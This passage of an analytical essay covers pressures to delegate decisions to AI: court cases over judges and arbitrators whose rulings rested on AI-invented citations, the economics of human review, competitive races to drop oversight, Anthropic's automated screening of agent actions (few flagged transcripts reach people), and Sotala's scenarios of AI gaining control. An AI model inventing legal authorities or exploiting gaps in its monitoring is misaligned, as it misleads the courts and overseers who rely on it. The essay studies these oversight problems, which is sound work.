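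The Chinese rule settles who has formal authority, but real authority also depends on how hard it is for a judge to disagree with the AI. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. An overworked judge can accept the recommendation with no extra work, or reject it and face more paperwork and perhaps an awkward conversation with a superior. The later rule should have weakened that pressure, because it also lets judges decline the AI's help. Whether it did in practice depends on how court presidents treat judges who often depart from the recommendations.

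Estonia never built a robot judge, though it often appears in lists of countries that have one. In 2019 *Wired* reported that the Estonian justice ministry wanted an AI judge for small claims of less than €7,000. The story spread widely, but in 2022 the ministry denied ever having such a project, or even the ambition. It had been looking at ways to automate procedural steps, such as those for collecting undisputed debts, which is much closer to Germany's tax assessments than to a trial.

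### Rulings on judges who may have let AI decide

Judges can also hand their work to software unofficially, by using a chatbot without telling anyone. Several courts had to deal with suspicions of this in 2026.

In August 2025, the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot dismissed a Quebec care provider's claim for 1.225 million Canadian dollars from a health authority because the provider had missed a deadline in the contract. He relied on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. In *ARIHQ v. CCSMTL* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority. Sheehan set the award aside and told the parties to choose another arbitrator.

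Sheehan argued that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Drawing on earlier judgments, he added that people who try to write down the reasons for a first impression often discover that it was wrong. An arbitrator who gets his reasons from a machine loses this check, even if he reached the conclusion himself. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use clerks and research assistants, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons.

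Jeanniot gave a different account, telling the journal Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, which he did not check. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying he "relied in good faith" on the service. If this is true, a person made the decision and the software added false support for it. Invented cases prove that nobody checked the citations, but they are weaker evidence of who chose the outcome. The outcome was defensible, since Quebec's appeal court had enforced similar deadlines. Sheehan's best answer is that looking for real cases might have changed Jeanniot's mind.

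The health authority had defended the award by pointing to Chinook, a tool that Canadian immigration officers use. Refused applicants had complained that the software made the decisions, and federal judges had rejected their complaints. Sheehan found the comparison unhelpful because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had decided. The immigration department describes Chinook as a spreadsheet that displays an applicant's details more conveniently, with no AI or decision-making algorithm, which puts it at level 1.

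Sheehan also warned that programs follow a fixed logic too rigid for judicial decisions that involve discretion. This is truer of the German tax software than of a language model, which can argue either side of a case. Still, sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, which gives his claim some support.

He left open the possibility of upholding awards in which AI played a minor part or was used on a less important issue. India's Supreme Court was stricter, holding in July 2026 that a ruling based on fake precedents generated by AI is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake material had no effect on the result. The Indian rule is simple to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it cancels correct decisions, and the parties must then pay for another hearing.

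The Indian rule could have changed the outcome of a South African case. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one, and an acting judge ordered that they stay where they were while he appealed. The ruling contained at least 11 wrong citations or quotations, including one to a case that did not exist. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), the three appeal judges in the High Court of South Africa nevertheless agreed that the order was right and dismissed the father's appeal. Under the Indian rule, the order would have been void if AI had invented the nonexistent case, and the children might have had to change schools in the middle of the year.

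The South African court made no finding that AI was used, and two of its judges declined to discuss the matter. The third, Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself. She wrote that if she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a hearing before a court. She sent the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. Broughton (2026) reports in *South Africa* that Opperman also saw a gap in the rules, because the body that disciplines permanent judges has no clear authority over acting ones.

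Her remark about machines is not binding on other courts, because the result did not depend on it. It is still a clear statement from a senior judge that a machine's ruling would be unconstitutional, and Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* describes it as the first in South Africa. Opperman also looked for cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had let AI decide the outcome, and found none. The Quebec case does not contradict her, since Jeanniot was an arbitrator. The best-known example she found of a judge using AI was Colin Birss in England, who used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, called it "jolly useful" and remained responsible for the result.

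The court's decision in the US case *Phillips v. Parlade* was much narrower than the headlines about a judge who had outsourced a ruling to AI. Matthew Phillips filed five motions in a Nevada family court in 2023, and Judge Mari Parlade denied them because they lacked a heading that the local rules required. Phillips said that his motions did contain the heading, though not in capital letters, and that a human reader would have noticed it. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, he took this as proof that AI had made the decision and sued the judge.

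His evidence was weak, because a hurried clerk or an ordinary text search could have made the same mistake. The federal court did not examine that evidence. It dismissed the case in August 2026 because American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, and issuing a ruling is a judicial act. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, notes that nothing in the decision supports the allegation that Parlade used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the court also did not hold that a judge may lawfully let AI decide. Immunity prevents a litigant from suing the judge personally, but the litigant can still appeal the ruling.

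Courts already have a test for human helpers that would also suit AI. In 1999 the lawyer Dario Milo, then a trainee, wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award in South Africa, following the arbitrator's views and instructions. The losing party found out from the bill and complained that the trainee had decided the case. Milo (2026) recalls in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that the Supreme Court of Appeal asked whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues" and found that he had. Because the test is about who really decides, a judge who tells a chatbot what to conclude and why, then corrects its draft, would probably pass, while one who asks it who should win and signs the answer would not.

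It is hard to find out which of these happened, because courts keep their deliberations secret and litigants have no right to see a judge's drafts. The suspicions in Quebec and South Africa came to light only because of crude errors, which AI may or may not have made. As models make fewer mistakes, delegation will become harder to detect and also more tempting.

Disclosure rules could help, but countries differ on what judges must disclose. Under New Zealand's guidance, judges need not disclose that they used a chatbot, and judges in England generally need not describe their preparatory work. The Council of Europe's non-binding guidelines of December 2025 give parties a right to know which parts of a ruling involved generative AI. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made. A litigant could then challenge the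 disclosed use of AI instead of searching the ruling for invented cases. But even an honest disclosure would not solve the problem from *Loomis*, because a judge may not know how much a persuasive draft changed her mind.

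## What economic pressures push towards delegation?

A judge who lets a chatbot draft a ruling saves an afternoon, and a firm that lets software make a million decisions can save a department's wages. Software can also act faster than a person can react and make more decisions than any staff could review. Cost, speed or volume alone can be enough to end human sign-off, and competition can end it even where review was worthwhile.

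### Cost, speed and scale

The simplest pressure is cost. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and settles six small insurance claims an hour, each decision costs the insurer $5. Software that does it for five cents saves almost $1 million a year on 200,000 claims. Lower costs also lead organizations to take on work that they would not have paid a person to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

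Speed creates a pressure to delegate that is separate from cost. In algorithmic trading, a program decides what to buy or sell and sends the order itself. Suppose a share rises to $10.02 on one exchange while someone on another still offers it at $10.00. The fastest programs respond in far less than a thousandth of a second, whereas a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a flash of light. If a trader had to approve the purchase, a rival's program would buy the shares before she had read the price, so the opportunity would be lost even if she worked for free and never made a mistake.

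People in such firms therefore make their decisions in advance. They choose the strategy, limit how much money the program may risk, and decide when to switch it off. The program's trades take effect at once, and exchanges cancel only those that are obvious errors, so each trade is at level 4 and close to level 5.

In August 2012 a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, puts the loss at $440 million and takes it as a sign that some companies will accept such risks if the potential profit is large enough. The regulator fined Knight for having inadequate automatic limits on its orders, which means that it wanted better automated checks, and it did not demand that people approve trades.

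A large volume of decisions is hard for people to review, even when each one is easy to check and none is urgent. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each for ten seconds would have taken about 17,000 full-time staff. Anthropic instead uses software to screen every action beforehand, and the software blocked about one in 47,000.

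Other software checks what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Reviewing so few may be a sensible use of people's time, since most of the billion decisions were presumably trivial. But software ranks the flagged transcripts, so probably nobody will read a serious case that it ranks below the top 50 or so.

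### When is a human reviewer worth paying for?

Whether review pays depends on how often the machine is wrong, how much its mistakes cost, and how good the reviewer is. Suppose an insurer's software settles claims and each wrong decision costs $1,000. A reviewer catches half of the software's errors, but she also wrongly reverses 1 per cent of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong with probability *p*, her review is worth, on average,

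0.5 × *p* × $1,000 − 0.01 × (1 − *p*) × $1,000

per decision. With an error rate of 10 per cent, she saves $50 by catching errors and loses $9 through wrong reversals, so review is worth $41. With an error rate of 2 per cent, she saves $10 and loses $9.80, which leaves 20 cents.

These figures do not include her pay. If she earns $60 an hour and each review takes ten minutes, a review costs $10. The insurer should then keep her only at the higher error rate. Below an error rate of about 1.96 per cent, she does more harm than good even if she works for free. The same was probably true of the managers who overruled a hiring test and ended up with workers who left sooner.

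The result changes when a missed error costs far more than a wrong reversal. Suppose software clears repaired lifts to carry passengers, and 2 per cent of the lifts it clears are unsafe. Missing an unsafe lift costs $100,000 on average, while wrongly holding back a safe one still costs $1,000.

| Error rate | Cost of a missed error | Saved by catching errors | Lost through wrong reversals | Value of review |
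|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $50.00 | $9.00 | $41.00 |
| 2% | $1,000 | $10.00 | $9.80 | $0.20 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $1,000.00 | $9.80 | $990.20 |

The same reviewer is now worth $990.20 per lift. Not counting her pay, she is worth keeping until the software wrongly clears only about one lift in 5,000. A firm that follows this arithmetic will stop having people review small claims long before it stops having them review lifts, even if the software is equally accurate at both.

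The insurer can also review only some claims. Suppose its software gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, and the tenth of claims with the lowest confidence scores contains 80 per cent of the errors. The error rate in that tenth is 16 per cent, so reviewing one of those claims is worth $71.60. Reviewing the rest would lose money. The insurer would keep a few reviewers for the low-confidence claims and let the software settle the other 90 per cent by itself.

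The calculation assumes that the reviewer still catches half the errors when they become rare, which real reviewers may not manage. It also ignores that some of the loss may fall on other people. If injured passengers bear $99,000 of the $100,000, the lift company loses only $1,000, and review is again worth 20 cents to it. The company's share of the loss depends on liability law and insurance.

### Why a firm may withhold authority from a better AI

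The reviewer in this example works equally hard however good the machine is, but in the model by Athey and colleagues, the employee makes less effort when the AI has the final say. A firm can lose so much from this that it leaves the decision with her, even if the AI succeeds more often.

Suppose a firm would earn $100 from the best available project and $90 from the one its employee likes most. She would get half as much satisfaction from the project that is best for the firm as from her own favourite. The harder she works, the more likely she is to find out which project is which. Without an AI, she succeeds 80 per cent of the time and chooses her favourite, so the firm earns $72 on average. Now the firm gets an AI that finds the best project 80 per cent of the time, and must decide who has the final say.

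If the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only in the 20 per cent of cases where the AI finds nothing. Under the simplest version of the model, she cuts her effort to a fifth and succeeds 16 per cent of the time. The firm earns $80 from the AI's projects and $2.88 from hers, for a total of $82.88.

If the employee has the final say, she has more reason to work, because otherwise she often ends up with a project she likes only half as much. She succeeds 48 per cent of the time, and the firm uses the AI's answer when she has none. Her projects earn $43.20 and the AI's earn $41.60, for a total of $84.80. The firm earns more by leaving the decision with her, even though the AI finds an answer far more often.

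The same drop in effort explains why a less reliable AI can be more profitable. If the AI in this example succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, the employee would keep the final say but work slightly less hard, and the firm would earn $70.80, less than the $72 it earned without AI. A firm may even choose an AI whose recommendations the employee dislikes, because she will work harder to avoid them.

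These results are a reason to limit delegation only until the AI becomes reliable enough. With the numbers used here, the firm should give the AI the final say once it succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time. The model also leaves out other ways firms can keep people alert, such as bonuses for catching mistakes. More broadly, Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does parts of their jobs.

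The employee loses some real authority even while she keeps formal authority. The 80 per cent AI's choice goes ahead in about 42 per cent of cases and hers in 48 per cent. In the rest, neither finds anything.

### How competition can remove review that both firms want

The firm in that example earns more by leaving the employee in charge, so doing so would not put it at a competitive disadvantage. But a firm does lose out to competitors when its caution mainly benefits others. Suppose two firms, A and B, use software to screen tenants for landlords, and each has people who check the reports. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars.

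| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If only one of two tenant-screening firms drops human review, it can offer instant reports at a lower price and take customers from its rival. If both drop it, neither gains customers from the other, but the lower prices remain. Stories about wrongly rejected tenants also make landlords trust both firms less.

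If B keeps review, A earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither owner thinks the software is wiser than the staff and both would prefer that people check the reports.

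The trap disappears if enough customers pay for human judgement. Suppose landlords value checked reports so much that the only firm keeping review earns 9 instead of 6, while its rival earns 9 instead of 12. Each firm then does better by keeping review, whatever the other does. The arbitration service that advertises "100% human judgment" is evidently counting on such customers.

It also disappears if a firm bears the cost of its own accidents. If wrongly rejected tenants could recover 3 million a year from any firm that dropped review, a firm would earn 9 million by dropping it while the other kept it, less than the 10 million it would earn by keeping it too. If the other firm dropped review, a firm would earn 5 million by doing the same and 6 million by keeping it. Compensation of only 1 million would be too small, and both firms would still drop review and pay.

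A law requiring both firms to keep review would raise their profits from 8 to 10, so they might well lobby for it. A private agreement is harder because each firm would gain by breaking it, and competition law may forbid such an agreement.

The game also doesn't apply where the software makes so few mistakes that both firms would earn 11 without review. In that case, the firms would have dropped review because it was wasteful. From outside, this looks the same as the trap, since in both cases the reviewers lose their jobs and the firms say the software works well. An observer would have to know what happened to the tenants to tell the two apart.

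### Sotala's race to reduce human control

Kaj Sotala applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" (2015), which he wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, considers the possibility that an AGI's owners would release it themselves. Many writers had imagined instead that it would escape from developers who were trying to confine it. Sotala developed the idea in a 2018 book chapter. His summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists economic benefit and competitive pressure as possible motives, along with crime, ethical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation.

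The economic argument starts from firms' long history of automating what they can, because machines cost less or do the job better. A company that lets an AI run part of its business has to give it enough freedom to act. Rivals that refuse are likely to fall behind. They must then make their own AIs more capable and autonomous than the first company's, which puts pressure on that company in turn. Sotala expected this to begin while AI was still limited to narrow tasks, and credit scoring and Uber's software suggest he was right.

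He also saw that the race could slow if large established firms hesitated to put an AI in charge, since a malfunction could cost them a great deal. But their hesitation would give startups a chance to overtake them. Like the tenant-screening firm, a startup doesn't bear the full cost of its accidents. If it is worth $5 million and causes $100 million of damage, it can lose only the $5 million, while an established firm might have to pay the whole bill.

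Knight Capital's loss fits this account less well than Sotala suggests. The loss nearly ruined the company, which merged with a rival within a year, so competition did remove a firm that controlled its software poorly. But the rival was also a high-speed trading firm, and trading by algorithm continued without a return to human approval.

Sotala describes another way for an AI to gain power, without formal authority. Suppose an AI only advises a company, and its advice has never been wrong. A manager whose decision fails can blame the AI if she followed its advice, but may lose her job if she ignored it. Nobody wants to take that risk, so the AI is in control in practice. Because this pressure comes from managers' interests rather than the firm's, it could lead them to accept bad advice even when questioning it would be more profitable for the firm.

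The weak point in the race argument is its assumption that less human control brings more business. The shop that Anthropic let an AI run in 2025 lost money, and an owner who copied it would have fallen behind a human shopkeeper. The race begins in a line of work only once AI is good enough at it. Sotala also describes only what could happen and does not claim to know how likely it is.

### AI companies as a test case

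AI developers should feel these pressures more than almost anyone. They have the best models and compete closely, and some of them publicly warn about losing control of AI. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity.

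When software speeds up one part of a job, the slowest remaining part matters more. If a code change takes ten hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour, review grows from a sixth of the total time to two-thirds. The next obvious saving is to automate the review. Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep up with Claude, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic calculates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai, in code that human engineers had written.

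By August, Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, compared with about 1 per cent in March, KSL reports. "Leading" here means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of the research Anthropic measured. Anthropic also delegated the measurement to Claude, according to IT之家, with one copy investigating how the company carried out each type of task and another assigning the grades. This is a reason not to rely too much on the exact percentage.

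People still choose most of the goals. In one experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people kept much of the authority because they had picked the problem and decided how to score it.

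#### METR's assessment

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

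The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that might help other developers go faster. This makes the estimate harder to check, but it also suggests that Anthropic takes its rivals seriously.

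Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if progress really has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If better methods account for all of the acceleration, they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes experiments as well as researchers' work, and a simple model in which the two matter equally implies that the work has sped up four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. A company that stopped delegating this work to AI would lose most of that speed.

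In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR gives AI too much credit for that acceleration, and that AI's share falls below half if one counts the extra computing power Anthropic probably bought for experiments. In the model he uses, quadrupling researchers' output alone would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling computing power too would make it four times as fast. This matters more for regulators, who could limit computing power, than for whether firms have reason to delegate. By Tadepalli's account, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power if AI had made its researchers faster, so part of that spending would be a result of delegation.

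#### Amodei's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what people intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. This wait delays the delegation of that research to the new model, though older models can continue it.

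In the simple game, a firm never gives up an advantage alone. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The real sacrifice seems much smaller, because research continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presents a forecasting model in which the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

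Amodei also proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt this longer wait unless its competitors must do so too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. Whether or not he is right about the company's duty, Anthropic's behaviour is close to what the game predicts, since it makes a small concession alone and asks for a law before it makes a large one. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic likewise expects its figures on delegation to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

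Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he believes a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, caution brings a firm better staff and more business, so firms may not face a prisoner's dilemma.

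This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in presenting his company as a good example. The 14-day wait will test the idea, because rivals can use that time. His view would gain support if OpenAI or Google adopted a similar wait without a law, or if Anthropic kept its own after falling behind. If Anthropic dropped the wait as soon as a competitor released a better model, the two-firm game would have predicted its behavior better.

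## What political pressures push towards delegation?

Competition explains less of the delegation by governments than by firms, because governments rarely lose customers to faster rivals. Governments have other reasons to hand decisions to software. Voters may distrust officials, courts may have years-long backlogs, and unpopular decisions may cost ministers elections. Armies fear the enemy will act first, and some rulers would like staff who never refuse an order.

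### Officials who take bribes

Corruption makes AI look attractive as a decision-maker because software has no use for a bribe. When Edi Rama promised that Diella, Albania's virtual minister, would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", several of the country's former ministers were in prison or facing trial. The mayor of the capital was in jail on corruption charges and a former deputy prime minister was on the run, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Albanian voters could like the idea without believing that software was wise, as long as they expected less corruption than under the officials it would replace.

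Many people outside Albania make a similar comparison. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that each cover about 1,000 people from around the world. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, also from CIP, reports that respondents trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots. Yet they did not trust the companies that make the chatbots. These attitudes are hard to reconcile, because the companies decide how their chatbots behave.

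The usual objection to the claim that software is incorruptible is that someone can bribe the person who configures it. Suppose 100 procurement officers each award contracts worth €10 million a year. A firm that bribes one of them can corrupt at most €10 million of spending. If a single program ranks all the bids instead, firms can no longer bribe individual officers, but a bribe to whoever sets the program's weights can affect €1 billion.

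Using software to score bids makes a bribe to change the settings easier to detect, if outsiders can see those settings. An auditor can run last year's bids through the program with the old settings and the new ones and list every contract that would have gone to someone else, which she cannot do with an officer's judgement. Whether software reduces corruption therefore depends heavily on whether the government publishes the settings, and a government that is hiding corruption has a reason to keep them secret.

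The best evidence on corruption comes from online tendering, in which people still choose the winner. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2016) examines public works in India and Indonesia after governments moved tenders online, where officials could no longer keep the documents from firms they disliked. Prices did not fall, but roads in India got better, delays in Indonesia got shorter, and more of the winning firms came from outside the region. Governments got these benefits by taking away officials' control over who could bid, so a minister who wants cleaner tenders can get part of the way without delegating the decision.

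### Budgets and backlogs

The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had about 38,000 open cases at the end of 2019 and almost 77,000 in March 2025. Some defendants were waiting for trial dates in 2028 or later.

A small increase in a court's output can turn a growing backlog into a shrinking one. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a month and finishes 950, so its backlog grows by 600 a year. If software that summarises evidence and drafts routine orders lets the same judges finish 10 per cent more, they complete 1,045 a month and the backlog shrinks by 540 a year. Hiring 10 per cent more judges would do the same, but recruiting them takes years and the state must then pay their pensions for decades, so a finance ministry will usually prefer the software.

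A backlog of cases creates pressure to reduce the hours of human work per case, which may or may not lead governments to delegate decisions to software. In December 2025, for example, the British government responded to the Crown Court's backlog by proposing that one judge, rather than twelve jurors, decide many cases likely to end in a sentence of three years or less.

Some governments have made automation a target in itself. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi announced that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) over three years and become the first "AI-native" government by 2027. Akin's *Abu Dhabi Aims to be World's First Fully AI-Native Government* (2025) lists the goals, which include automating "100% of processes", introducing more than 200 AI systems and creating over 5,000 jobs. The courts will probably miss the 2027 deadline, because their AI platform's rollout should run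 into 2028.

It is also unclear what counts towards the target. A system that collects an applicant's documents and shows them to an official has automated a process, although the official still decides. If the government counts such systems, it could reach 100 per cent with every decision at level 1 or 2. But a numerical target rewards a department only for removing human steps, so managers will tend to treat doubtful cases as suitable for automation.

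Errors push against delegation because they lead to appeals. Suppose an agency saves $50 on each of 100,000 decisions by automating them, or $5 million in all, and each appeal costs it $1,000 to hear. If 2 per cent of people appeal, the agency still saves $3 million, but if 5 per cent appeal, it saves nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can misjudge this badly. AI also makes it easier for citizens to write appeals, so an agency that budgets for the old appeal rate may save less than it expects.

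Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that the pressure to delegate will reinforce itself. Politicians focus on visible crises, in which human deliberation looks slow, so institutions bypass it. People then lose the skills and standing they would need to challenge AI systems, which makes bypassing human deliberation look even more sensible. In his simulation, people's capacity to govern declines past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions.

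Sahoo derived these dates from equations that he chose and has not fitted to any real institution, so they are not much use as a forecast. The first steps of his argument are more believable, since a long queue of defendants attracts more political attention than a gradual loss of expertise. He proposes that constitutions protect the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term and require people to deliberate over the most important decisions, even though this is slower. These proposals would be unwelcome to a finance minister facing a backlog.

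### Who gets the blame

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, explained in *The Blame Game* (2011) why officials may care more about avoiding blame than about doing well. People tend to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. If a minister's reform saves a thousand families €100 each and costs another thousand €100 each, she can expect more anger than gratitude.

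Hood described three ways officials can limit blame. They can present events more favourably, arrange for someone else to be responsible, or change how they decide so that there is less to criticise, for example by following a fixed procedure instead of using their judgement. Software helps with the last two. It puts a supplier or a technical agency between the minister and the decision, and it makes a refusal the result of a calculation instead of an official's choice.

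*Shifting the Blame* (2012), by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, describes an experiment showing that delegation can shift blame. One participant could divide money fairly among four people, divide it unfairly in favour of herself and one other person, or let that other person choose. Those who lost out could then punish either of the two. When the second person made the unfair choice, most of the punishment fell on him, even though the first had good reason to expect that choice. The possibility of punishment was also a strong motive for delegating. Others blamed the second person partly because he could have been fair, so people may be less willing to blame a program that did what its owner set it up to do.

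In 2020, England's school-leaving exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered nearly 40 per cent of the teachers' grades. Pupils protested, and within four days the government went back to the teachers' assessments. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm" for almost derailing pupils' grades.

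Ofqual's grading algorithm worked as designed. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had instructed Ofqual to keep the overall spread of grades close to that of earlier years, which predictably meant lowering many grades. The head of Ofqual and the top civil servant in the education department lost their posts, while Williamson kept his for another year. Blame still came back to the government, which had to give up the policy, but Williamson largely escaped it even though he had made the most important choice.

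Blame came back so fast because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Williamson had also kept the power to reverse the policy, so they knew whom to ask. Blame returns more slowly when a system harms people one at a time, through letters, and each recipient thinks the problem is theirs alone. Politicians who have advertised a system as their own idea will find it harder to disown, which is a risk for Rama if Diella ever starts ranking bids.

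Ministers also want credit for popular decisions, which limits how much they delegate. If Hood is right, software should take over refusals and fines well before grants and hospital openings. If governments automated the popular decisions just as eagerly, that would be evidence against this account.

### Armies and speed

A missile that appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in less than 17 if it flies at 900. A crew that must identify it, report to an officer and wait for permission may run out of time, so since the 1980s the US Navy has used a gun called Phalanx that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A sailor switches it on and can stop it, so it is at level 3. Level 4 doesn't exist for weapons that kill, because nobody can appeal afterwards.

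Commanders who choose targets and plan attacks usually have hours, but they can face similar pressure. If one side's software proposes a strike ten minutes after a drone spots a column of tanks, and the other side's staff need a day to do the same, the slower side's targets will often have moved before it strikes. A state that keeps human review may risk losing a war, while the tenant-screening firms in the prisoner's dilemma risked some of their profits. No court can enforce an agreement between enemies to slow down.

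Generals have their own reasons to keep people involved, however, because speed is of little benefit if a weapon attacks its own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. A panel that advises the Pentagon concluded that operators needed more control over the system.

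American policy leaves a lot of room for judgement about how much human involvement is enough. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new kinds before development and again before use. Under the directive, people therefore exercise judgement mainly when they design the weapon and decide when to use it, and the weapon may then choose its own targets.

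Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. This was an easier promise than most, because neither country gains if the other starts a nuclear war by accident. The promise has no means of verification, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president with a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack depends on what the warning system reports, much like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had enough time and doubt to overrule it and judge the report a false alarm.

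### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic publicly disputed who may limit the military's delegation to AI. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

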